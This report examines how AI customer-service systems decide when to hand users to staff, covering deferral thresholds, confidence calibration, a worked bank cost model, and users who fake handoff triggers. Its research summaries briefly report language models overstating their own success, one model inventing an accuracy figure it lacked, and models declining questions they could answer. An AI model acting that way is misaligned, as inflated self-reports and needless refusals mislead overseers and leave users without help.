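# Designing AI handoffs to humans when users can fake the trigger or be denied the exit

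## How AI systems hand users to people, and two ways the handoff fails

Many companies and public bodies now use an AI system to answer customers' questions and carry out simple tasks first, by chat or phone, and staff take some of the cases it cannot finish. A handoff is the transfer of a case from an AI system to a person, who then serves the user or decides the case. The operator's escalation policy is the set of rules on what triggers a handoff, who receives the case, how fast they receive it and what powers they have.

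The arrangement is older than AI. Researchers who study service operations call the first stage a gatekeeper, meaning a person or machine, such as a receptionist or phone menu, that users must get past to reach an expert. An AI gatekeeper can finish far more cases by itself than a phone menu could, so more money now depends on when it hands users to an expert.

A handoff policy is hard to write mainly because users don't always signal honestly and operators don't always want the right cases to reach staff. Users who want a person can feed the system nonsense until it gives up, and operators under pressure to cut staff costs can make a person very hard to reach.

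### From trigger to decision

A handoff starts with a trigger, a feature of the conversation or the customer's data that the policy defines as a reason to stop. The case is then routed to a person. Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* describes a setup for developers in which software called an adapter catches the handoff message, extracts the conversation from it and sends the case to an available staff member with the right skills.

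Often no staff member is free, and the user has to wait. Declan Ivory runs customer support at Fin, an AI support product from the software company Intercom. In Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, Ivory advises operators to tell the system when their staff work. If the system doesn't have these hours, it may flatly refuse a customer and leave them with nowhere to go, which Ivory considers worse than having no escalation guidance.

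An AI system that hands a user to a person should also pass on the record of the conversation. Microsoft passes on the full history, the last topic, the customer's own phrases and an optional private note to the person taking over. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, report a survey in which customers preferred "warm" transfers, where whoever passes the case on also explains it, to "cold" ones without context, even when the warm transfer meant a longer wait. Passing on a transcript is only partly a warm transfer, because somebody still has to read it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found that three commercial products each pass context along, but found no evidence that the person receiving it has understood it.

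The staff member then decides, within the powers the operator has granted. If staff can only read out the same policy text, the handoff adds cost without solving the problem.

### What sets off a handoff

Low confidence is the trigger with the most theory behind it. The system makes a prediction, estimates the chance that the prediction is right, and passes the case to a person if the estimate falls below a threshold. The system's own decision not to answer is called deferral (also abstention or rejection).

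The model's estimate of its own accuracy is the weak part. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments, and compared the accuracy implied by each model's behaviour with its real accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. They also told the models how reliable a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Newer models have since replaced these and the exact figures will have changed, but when an operator swaps one model for another, the handoff rate may still jump even if the written policy stays the same.

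An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from anything the system was built or trained to handle. A confidence score can miss this, because a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to pick one even for gibberish. Language models do better on a standard test that mixes familiar requests with ones outside the assistant's scope. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, against 58.1% for an older kind of classifier. The paper calls catching such requests the central requirement for safe deployment. Running a large model on every message is expensive, so Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use a cheaper classifier first and call the language model only where the classifier is unsure.

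A system can detect repeated failure to understand with a simple counter, without such an estimate. Twilio's sample instructions in *Escalate to a human agent* set the limit at two failed attempts. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin offers to transfer customers to a person when they repeat themselves across three turns. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between AI systems and people, adds a cap on the number of steps the system may take before it must ask for help.

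Some cases go to a person because of their subject, even if the AI could handle them well. Twilio's sample list includes billing disputes and account security, and *A2H* requires approval for irreversible actions such as transferring funds. Operators can also base rules on data the customer does not type in, for example an order total above a set amount. Those rules are harder to trigger falsely than rules based on the topic a user claims.

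An explicit request can also trigger a handoff. Fin hands over immediately when a customer clearly asks for a person, but only offers to do so if the customer types just "agent" or tries to leave right after the greeting. If the operator hasn't set up a route to staff, Fin doesn't offer a handoff. Many products treat signs of anger as a trigger too.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often such triggers occurred in one real service. In August 2024 the Chinese retailer Alibaba let an AI system handle 11,069 customer chats while staff supervised. A monitoring algorithm passed 44.1% of them to the supervisor because the request was beyond the AI, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over another 12.3% on their own judgement, and the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone. Alibaba had picked these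 chats because they involved standard issues suited to automation. A current system would probably finish more of them alone.

That 35.0% is a containment rate, the share of contacts begun with the AI system that end without a transfer to a person. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the user's problem was solved. The two can be hard to tell apart on operators' dashboards. Zendesk counts conversations that end on the AI's default reply among those that never reached a person, and Microsoft's *Measuring copilot outcomes* allows a conversation to count as resolved when the user never answers the closing question.

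### Forced handoffs and trapped users

A faked trigger is a false signal, such as nonsense speech or an invented problem, that a user sends to cause a handoff. If it works, the result is a forced handoff. Faking triggers is common enough that *Customer Service Hacks to Help You Get an Actual Human*, a guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people, recommends mumbling.

The opposite failure is the trapped user, who cannot reach a person even though the AI system cannot resolve their problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected complaints of this kind from bank customers in 2023. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* includes one from a cardholder whose payment was due that day. The bank's virtual assistant kept sending the cardholder in circles, and they expected a late fee as a result. The bureau also found, as PBS reported, that older customers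 and those whose main language is not English may get stuck in such loops.

A handoff is needless if the AI system would have resolved the case, regardless of how the user got through. Someone who mumbles to get past a bot may well have a problem that the bot cannot solve, and may have already asked for a person.

| | Signals honestly | Fakes a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a person** | Asks for staff because a payment has vanished. The handoff is right, and refusing it traps the user. | Mumbles until the phone system gives up, because the payment has vanished and asking did not work. The handoff is forced but not needless. |
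| **Does not need a person** | Asks for staff to read out a balance. The handoff is needless but not forced. | Invents a fraud report to get a balance read out sooner. The handoff is both forced and needless. |

The operator cannot see which cell a user is in. A strong accent on a bad line can sound just like deliberate mumbling, so a rule that ignores garbled speech will keep honest callers, as well as fakers, from reaching a person. It will also block the people in the top right cell, who had a real problem and resorted to a trick.

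Needless handoffs can also happen without any dishonesty. Intercom warns operators that most customers accept an offer to talk to a person even when Fin could have resolved the issue. Intercom has a financial interest in saying this, since it bills for resolutions and not for escalated conversations, but the claim is plausible because users can't know what the AI could have done for them.

Tests of handoff systems mostly cover the left-hand column. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and sorts their cases. A separate component watches for customers who want to end the chat or who show signs of vulnerability, and points them to other help, such as a specialist phone line. Its precision (the share of its handoffs that were needed) and its recall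 (the share of needed handoffs that it made) both exceeded 90%. These are the right two measures to report, because low precision means needless handoffs and low recall means missed ones. But the team measured both with a set of trigger phrases, so a customer who feigned distress to get the phone number would presumably count as a success.

### An illustrative bank assistant

We can price these failures using an invented bank, whose figures are all illustrative. Every contact starts with the bank's AI assistant, which receives 10,000 a day.

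| Illustrative figures | Routine | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a day | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the AI resolves | 95% | 30% | 75.5% |
| Contacts the AI resolves | 6,650 | 900 | 7,550 |
| Contacts the AI cannot resolve | 350 | 2,100 | 2,450 |
| Share people resolve | 95% | 95% | 95% |

An AI contact costs $0.50, a human contact $6 and an unresolved problem $20. If the bank blocked every handoff to a human, containment would be 100%, resolution 75.5% and the daily cost $54,000, including $49,000 from unresolved problems. If it could somehow hand over all the hard contacts and none of the routine ones, containment would fall to 70%, resolution would rise to 95% and the daily cost would drop to $33,000.

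A needless handoff wastes $7, made up of $6 for the person's time and an expected $1 from the 5% chance that the person fails at something the AI would have got right. Trapping a user with the AI wastes $13, because the unresolved problem costs $20 and a handoff would have cost $7.

That sum includes everyone's costs. Suppose only $5 of the $20 falls on the bank, and the customer bears the rest in late fees and lost time. A handoff then costs the bank $6.25 on average, while leaving the customer trapped costs it $5, so the bank saves $1.25 on each person it traps.

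### When the person is there to check

The people in the examples so far serve users, but in other systems they provide oversight, as when a fraud reviewer checks a payment, a moderator rules on a post or a clinician reads a scan that the software could not classify. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats customer support and fraud detection as having the same structure, with automation handling the easy cases and people taking the uncertain ones. That correctly describes how cases are divided, but the two failures do different amounts of harm in customer support and fraud detection.

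In a support queue, a user who fails to reach a person usually knows it and may complain, but a fraudster whose payment goes through without review has no reason to. Someone else bears the loss, which can be far larger. At the invented bank, one illustrative $2,000 payment to a scammer costs as much as 100 unresolved service problems, so it makes sense to accept many more needless handoffs to prevent one such payment than to prevent one unresolved problem.

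Forced handoffs also have different effects in support and oversight. In support, they mostly take up staff time and lengthen the queue for everyone else. In oversight, false alarms use up the attention that reviewers need for real ones, and a dishonest user may want a human reviewer because a good story might persuade one. A request for a person is good evidence that a support customer should get one, but weak evidence of whether a suspicious payment should go through.

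Oversight has also trapped users. One customer complained to the CFPB that a company was holding their money and they could reach only bots. A human support agent without the power to release the money would not have helped much.

Software can separate taking over a conversation from approving a reply. An Intercom rule can either hand the conversation to a person or keep it with the AI, Fin, and hold Fin's draft reply until a member of staff has answered or approved it. The operator also chooses what happens if nobody responds in time, and one option is for Fin to send its draft anyway. That is reasonable for a question about delivery times, but it removes the human check on a refund or an account unlock whenever staff are too busy to respond.

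## Setting the handoff threshold when users signal honestly

Suppose for now that users describe their problems as well as they can and the operator wants to minimize total cost, including its customers' losses. The operator still has to decide how likely the AI's failure must be before a person takes over. C. K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970, in work on pattern recognition.

### Chow's rule

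Chow's rule compares the expected loss from keeping a case with the loss from deferring it. If the system would get the case wrong with probability f, and an error causes a loss of L, then keeping the case has an expected loss of f × L. If deferring causes a fixed loss of c, the system should defer when f × L > c, that is, when f > c / L.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a deferral. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no if it is below 20%, and defer in between. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it should answer yes in both cases.

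Using illustrative figures for the invented bank, a handoff costs $7 on average, with $6 for staff time and $1 for the 5% risk that staff fail too. The $0.50 already spent on the AI doesn't affect the decision. If f is the AI's chance of failure and a failure costs $20, keeping the case with the AI costs $20 × f on average. The bank should hand over when this exceeds $7, which happens when f is above 7/20, or 35%.

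In general, the same rule is to defer when f > e + h / L, where e is the chance that the person fails and h is the cost of the person's time. For the bank, the threshold is 5% + 30% = 35%. If the stake is a $2,000 payment to a scammer instead of a $20 service problem, h / L falls to 0.3% and the threshold falls to 5.3%, assuming that the reviewer also errs 5% of the time. The threshold never falls below e, however high the stakes, because when f is below e the AI is more reliable than the person.

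*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a matching threshold for a junior AI agent that can escalate to a senior one, and adds a term for the cost of the remaining work. An agent with a lot of work left should escalate sooner, because continuing costs money too. If finishing a case alone would cost the bank another $1 in computing, the bank's threshold would fall from 35% to 30%.

All of this depends on knowing f. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when a system's confidence is off by a constant amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. A bank assistant that overestimated its chance of success by 20 percentage points would keep cases until their true chance of failure reached 55%. The comparison of costs still holds when confidence scores are only estimates, which in practice they always are, so the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) seems to go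 too far in calling Chow's rule inappropriate for such scores. But the operator should check on past cases that contacts near the threshold fail about 35% of the time.

### Setting an error rate instead of a price

Chow's rule requires a number for how bad an error is, and sometimes nobody can supply one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that must decide when to disengage. An operator without that number can instead choose a tolerable error rate and automate as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

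This approach measures coverage, the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk, the error rate on those cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied the tradeoff between them. When the confidence threshold is high, the system answers only the cases it is surest of, so coverage is low and errors should be rare. As the threshold falls, coverage grows and the error rate usually rises. Plotting selective risk against coverage at each threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

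*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) gives two points on such curves for 12 small and mid-sized language models. Average accuracy was 88.8% when the system kept the most confident 80% of its predictions, and 94.3% when it kept the most confident 50%. An operator who wanted errors below 10% would therefore have to hand off about half the cases, or somewhat fewer if a threshold between those two points met the target.

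A curve drawn from past cases doesn't guarantee anything about future ones, because a threshold may have done well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this. It starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a sample of cases with known answers. It sorts the sample by confidence and tries a threshold. Suppose n cases lie above the threshold and k of them are errors. The method then finds the error rate b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ, a small probability that the operator picks in advance. If the true error rate were higher than b, seeing so few errors would be even less likely. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to cover more cases, and if b is above the target, it tries a higher one. Each trial is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of trials.

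For a single threshold with no errors among the n sampled answers above it, the upper bound b on the error rate is given by (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 5%, 300 error-free answers give an upper bound just below 1%, while 50 give one of 5.8%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier got about 6.5% of them wrong when it had to answer every one. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method needs a score that ranks cases well, but the score doesn't have to be a true probability.

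Very low error targets can be unattainable. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers, which separate categories with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions, can guarantee zero errors on some data only by rejecting every case. In customer service, a company would then be paying for the AI while still handing every contact to a human.

A guarantee of this sort also covers only the average. An operator could meet a 5% target overall while the system failed most customers with a rare type of account. The target doesn't show whether the last few points of accuracy were worth the staff time. If an operator can estimate the cost of an error even roughly, Chow's rule is the better starting point, and the error rate is useful as a check.

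### When staff are better at some cases than others

The bank's 35% threshold is based on the assumption that staff are equally accurate on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the person's accuracy vary from case to case. If only mistakes matter and staff time is free, their rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to get that case right. If deferring instead always costs the same amount, the rule becomes Chow's.

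A high staff error rate can reverse the decision to hand off. Suppose bank staff get 40% of questions about foreign tax forms wrong, and the AI gets 50% wrong. A flat 35% threshold would send these questions to staff. But a handoff would cost an average of $6 + 0.4 × $20 = $14, while leaving the question with the AI would cost 0.5 × $20 = $10. The bank should keep these questions with the AI until it has trained its staff.

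The person's strengths can also affect what the model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model is too simple to fit both. If developers train the model for the best average accuracy without the deferral rule, it will probably do badly on both groups. Training the model and the rule together can let the model specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

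That kind of training is harder to do. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how much it can gain, for yes-or-no decisions, over first training the model and then learning when to defer. The worst-case loss from doing the two separately is at most the complexity of the deferral rule divided by the complexity of the model, so it shrinks as the model gets more complex. An operator that rents a large language model usually can't retrain it to suit its staff, but this result suggests that it loses little by learning only the deferral rule. It still needs records of what its staff decided and whether they were right, and many operators record only the decisions.

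In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both who gets the case and what extra material to buy for that person, before it has seen the material. For each expert, the system finds the source with the lowest expected loss, counting errors and fees, with the option of buying nothing. It then picks the expert with the lowest resulting loss. A bank could use this to choose between a general agent with the customer's full payment history and a fraud specialist with only the transcript. The specialist may be better when neither has the history, but adding it could make the general agent the better choice.

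They also found a flaw in one natural way to train such a system, which multiplies a score for the choice of expert by a score for the choice of material. In their example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice, but the training method picks the second because the first expert's high loss with advice counts against it, even though nobody would use that option. Their own method avoids this by estimating how often each combination of expert and material goes wrong.

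### Unfamiliar is not the same as likely to fail

To compute an out-of-distribution score, developers often turn past messages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then measures the distance from each new message to a nearby past message, such as the tenth-nearest. The operator picks a cut-off, such as the distance that only 5% of ordinary messages exceed, and treats anything further away as unfamiliar. Other scores use the probability that a language model assigns to the wording, or how evenly a classifier spreads its probability across the possible labels.

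None of these is the chance of failure that Chow's rule requires. If a customer asks for branch opening hours in rhyming verse, the message is unlike anything in the bank's records, but the AI will almost certainly answer correctly. Questions about where a payment has gone are among the most common a bank receives, yet the AI may fail every time because it can't see the other bank's records. The invented bank gets 3,000 hard contacts a day, so most of them must look quite familiar. If it deferred only on unfamiliarity, it would send the rhyming question to a human and leave the missing payment with the AI.

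A model can be confidently wrong on input that looks familiar. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested language models on picking the right holding, meaning a court's ruling on a point of law, from a list of options. The models could abstain, and some items had no correct option. On those items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%. The style of the questions would not have triggered a detector that looks for strange inputs. Making the model abstain whenever its confidence was below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find that cut-off. A bank's assistant faces the same problem when a customer asks which of three refund rules applies and none of them does.

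Out-of-distribution scores are still useful because an unfamiliar input is a reason to distrust the system's estimate of its own accuracy. If the bank has checked those estimates only on ordinary contacts, an estimated 10% chance of failure is unreliable for a message unlike any of them. The bank could make unfamiliarity a separate trigger. The system would first ask a clarifying question, then hand off to a human if the reply is just as unfamiliar.

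### How well language models predict their own failures

A confidence score can be poorly calibrated or bad at discriminating between successes and failures, and only poor calibration is easy to fix. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases scored at 70% confidence succeed. It discriminates well if successes tend to get higher scores than failures. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

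An operator can use past cases to correct poor calibration. If contacts marked "90% confident" succeed only 60% of the time, the operator can treat a score of 90% as 60%. But if successes and failures get the same scores, relabelling the scores can't separate them.

Models that attempt long tasks have been both overconfident and poor at ranking their correct work above their incorrect work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks and then judge whether the finished work was correct. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely above chance. A routine statistical correction cut the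 GPT model's average calibration error from 42 points to 1, but this kind of correction does not change the ranking.

Asking for the estimate before work begins may work slightly better. All three models ranked tasks a little more accurately before anyone had attempted them than after seeing the finished work, but the differences were too small to be sure of. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. They also asked for estimates partway through. The GPT and Claude models' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. A mid-conversation drop in confidence may therefore be a poor handoff trigger unless testing shows otherwise.

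Results are more hopeful for single, shorter tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about short programming tasks, but that most predicted better than chance which ones they would fail. Larger and newer models weren't generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving.

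Models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Current models differ a lot in how useful their stated confidence is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for answers with a confidence from 0 to 100. On the plain version of the test, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of those were right. Of the 20 answers it rated from 80 to 89, only 65% were right. That figure is imprecise because the group is small, but a threshold at 90 would have sent less accurate answers to a human. The same threshold would have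 caught none of GPT-5.6-sol's wrong answers.

Some models now decline most of the factual questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering partly, on the questions it doesn't get right. The rate was only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the next best model, Gemini 4 Carbon. But a model can also get a low rate by declining questions it could have answered, which in a bank would mean needless handoffs. Recalling a fact is also simpler than sorting out a disputed payment, where the model must predict whether a whole series of steps will work.

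Training can improve those predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. The AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated web shop, and from just above 0.5 to about 0.7 in two text-based games. Some of that came from how far along the task was, since a predictor given only the step number and the output length also did well. In further training on one of the games, the model mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, and it remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising those tasks early is the more useful skill for a handoff policy, because the system can hand a hopeless case to a human before the customer has spent much time on it.

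The model also has to act on its estimate. Barkan and colleagues offered models $1 for each task they solved and charged them $1 for each they failed, and found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline a question only when its confidence fell below about 39%, whereas the invented bank needs its assistant to defer below 65%.

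*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes, as a remedy in tests of language models, telling the model what threshold to use. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on small open models and found that the stated threshold had almost no effect. An instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% at one threshold, but with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models respond more to the threshold. In a test by Kalai and colleagues that Moon summarises, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

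Models choose better between answering and escalating when they are told the penalties and given room to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for escalating, and scored how often they chose the option with the lower expected penalty. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both the penalties and more reasoning. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely improved with the penalties alone, but reached 78.8% with reasoning as well. Further training on worked examples of the penalty calculation made it almost perfect, as long as the prompt contained a reliable figure for its accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

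These results favour keeping the threshold out of the prompt. The operator can collect a confidence score from the model, correct it using the operator's own past cases, and have ordinary software compare it with the 35% threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does something similar for content moderation, with a second model that estimates whether the first is right and a threshold based on the costs of errors and human review. The correction needs to be fitted on the same kind of cases the system will face. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than inviting the model to abstain.

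### The bank's baseline policy

The invented bank can't see which contacts are hard, so it uses a detector that combines signals such as these into a flag, and it hands over every flagged contact. The detector flags 70% of hard contacts and 5% of routine ones, which makes 2,100 + 350 = 2,450 handoffs a day. For simplicity, assume that the AI does equally well on flagged and unflagged hard contacts, and likewise for routine ones.

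| Illustrative figures | Contacts a day | Share unresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, handed over | 2,100 | 5% | 105 |
| Routine, handed over | 350 | 5% | 17.5 |
| Hard, kept by the AI | 900 | 70% | 630 |
| Routine, kept by the AI | 6,650 | 5% | 332.5 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **1,085** |

The daily cost is $5,000 for the AI, $14,700 for staff and $21,700 for unresolved problems, or $41,400 in total. That is $12,600 less than with no handoffs. Coverage and the containment rate are both 75.5%, and the resolution rate is 89.2%.

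Chow's rule confirms that the bank should act on the flag. The AI would fail on 60.7% of the flagged contacts, well above 35%, and it fails on 12.7% of the others, well below. The policy still makes plenty of mistakes. About 960 of the day's handoffs are needless, and about 960 of the contacts that the AI keeps are ones it can't resolve. (The two numbers match only because the bank happens to make as many handoffs as there are contacts that the AI can't resolve.)

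The bank could also make the detector more or less sensitive. The table adds two illustrative settings, which together with the baseline form a rough risk-coverage curve.

| Illustrative setting | Hard flagged | Routine flagged | Coverage | Selective risk | Unresolved | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoffs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 24.5% | 2,450 | $54,000 |
| Less sensitive | 50% | 1% | 84.3% | 16.6% | 1,475 | $43,920 |
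| Baseline | 70% | 5% | 75.5% | 12.7% | 1,085 | $41,400 |
| More sensitive | 80% | 12% | 67.6% | 10.8% | 890 | $42,240 |

The most sensitive setting leaves the fewest problems unresolved but costs more than the baseline. It adds 790 handoffs, and the AI would have failed on about 30% of them, so on average they cost more than they save. A bank trying to minimize its error rate would still choose this setting, and a bank trying to maximize its containment rate would choose no handoffs.

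Better detection would save more than a better threshold. The three settings with handoffs differ by at most $2,520 a day. A detector that flagged every hard contact and no routine ones would cut the baseline cost by $8,400, to $33,000. If the bank could predict exactly which contacts the AI would fail on and handed over only those, it would make the same 2,450 handoffs as now and pay $22,150.

### What the theory takes for granted

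These calculations assume that the contacts stay the same when the rule changes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee likewise holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test sample. Unlike photographs given to a classifier, customers can react to a new threshold, and a customer who learns that garbled speech leads to a person may start to mumble.

The bank also pays a fixed $6 for each handoff. On a busy day, an extra handoff makes everyone behind it in the queue wait longer. The $6 doesn't account for that delay, so a 35% threshold is too low.

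The bank also has to count the full $20 cost of an unresolved problem. If it counts only the $5 it bears itself, the same formula gives a threshold of 5% + 6/5, or 125%. The chance of failure can't exceed 100%, so a bank that applied Chow's rule only to its own costs would never hand anyone over.

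## What users do to reach a person, and how handoffs turn out

Callers who know what makes an automated system transfer them to a person can trigger the transfer deliberately, and popular guides teach them how. Researchers have good evidence on why people want to avoid the automated system and on what happens once staff take over, but almost none on how many people fake a trigger.

### Tricks that callers share

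Besides mumbling, AARP's guide suggests pressing zero, entering zero and the pound sign three times in a row, or answering every question with the word "complaint". Callers can also pick an option that companies tend to answer quickly, such as "cancel my account", and then feign ignorance so that staff reroute them. In *Secret phrases to get you past AI bot customer service*, the American radio host Komando (2025) tells callers to say they are returning a call, ask for a supervisor, press the pound key when the system wants an account number, wait ten seconds before answering, or choose a language that doesn't match their accent. Komando advises callers stuck in a loop to talk nonsense until the system has failed to understand them three times.

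Most of these tricks exploit a trigger that operators set up for honest users. Callers who falsely say they want to cancel exploit routing by subject, because companies often send customers who may leave straight to staff who try to keep them. Callers who talk gibberish exploit the limit on failed attempts. Dada and colleagues, drawing on interviews with the company BlackBeltHelp, describe chatbots that make a limited number of attempts at each request and then transfer the customer. The chatbot makes every attempt first because running it costs almost nothing, and gibberish uses up those attempts without the caller having to explain anything. Asking for a supervisor is different because the caller does want a person and says so.

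The evidence that the tricks work is anecdotal. AARP cites a test by the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in which the zero-and-pound trick worked at five of eight large American companies. AARP adds that the trick may soon stop working because a video about it went viral. Komando reports that claiming to return a call worked once, during an internet outage. Neither guide systematically tests its tricks on AI agents built on language models. These agents can ask a sensible follow-up question after a garbled sentence, or notice that a caller who asks to "cancel" keeps talking about a late parcel.

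No one seems to have measured how common faking is, or how many fakers had a problem that the machine could have solved. Call records alone would not be enough to tell, because a recording of someone mumbling doesn't show why they mumbled. The guides show that people are interested in the tricks, but many readers may never use them. An operator that wants a figure will have to make its own estimate.

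Operators have responded by disabling some of these tricks. Rob McDougall, who runs the contact-centre software company Upstream Works, told the trade publication CX Dive about calling an airline where pressing zero and repeating "agent", his usual methods, didn't work. He went through five or six submenus before he reached a person. McDougall calls such layers "speed bumps" and estimates that they keep about 15% of incoming calls from reaching staff. His estimate doesn't separate callers who found their answer on a website from those who hung up.

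Blocking honest requests may also lead more users to make dishonest ones. Komando advises callers to try direct commands first, and to pretend to be confused only if those fail.

Garbled speech can also be genuine. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied Alibaba, ran a field experiment, *Voice-based AI in Call Center Customer Service*. According to a summary by Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, voice-based AI could reduce complaints, but when it failed to recognise speech, customers complained more and wanted human service more. Speech recognition has improved since then, but an operator whose customers suddenly ask for staff after a new voice system goes live should still check for recognition errors before suspecting tricks.

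### Patients who bend the form

The evidence that people adapt their answers is better in British healthcare, where some patients have admitted it to researchers. Since October 2025, every general practice in the UK has had to offer an online form during practice hours for patients to describe what they need. Receptionists or clinicians read the form and decide the next step, which may be an appointment, a prescription or a request for more information. Some practices also use AI to help sort the forms. The form controls access to clinicians where patients must fill it in before speaking to one.

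Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 patients with anxiety or depression and 20 practitioners in the Bristol area in 2023 for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*. Some practitioners said that patients exaggerated their symptoms to get seen sooner, and some patients said they chose certain words for that purpose. One woman said she had to "kind of bend it" to make the form work, and that writing "I'm having a hard time" seemed to get her a doctor's appointment. She may well have been having a hard time, and learning which true thing to write is different from inventing a problem, but whoever reads the form can't easily tell the two apart.

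A study of mental health assessments among young people in the UK, *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, includes a clearer case of faking. One participant made up his questionnaire scores, putting about 10 for everything, because he thought a lower score would not qualify him for support. Others said they exaggerated to get an accurate result, because they believed the questionnaire could not capture how bad they felt.

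Practitioners in deprived areas told Archer and colleagues that patients with limited literacy or English might write too little for the form to be useful. Most practitioners found it hard to judge urgency from a sparse form, and some patients may have waited longer than they should have. If a practice becomes more sceptical because some patients exaggerate, those who understate their symptoms will wait even longer.

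The interviews also include a young woman who could not get around the forms. When she phoned her practice instead, staff told her to submit another one. She said she kept sending more information and waited about three weeks to see someone.

Interviews with 41 people can show that some patients alter their answers, but not how many do. Patients who agree to be interviewed about remote consultations may also have stronger views about them than most patients.

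### Why people avoid a bot that would be quicker

Some people use tricks to reach a person because a bot has failed them, but many would rather skip the bot even when it would save them time. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) measured this preference with experiments in which participants had to sit through some of the waits they chose.

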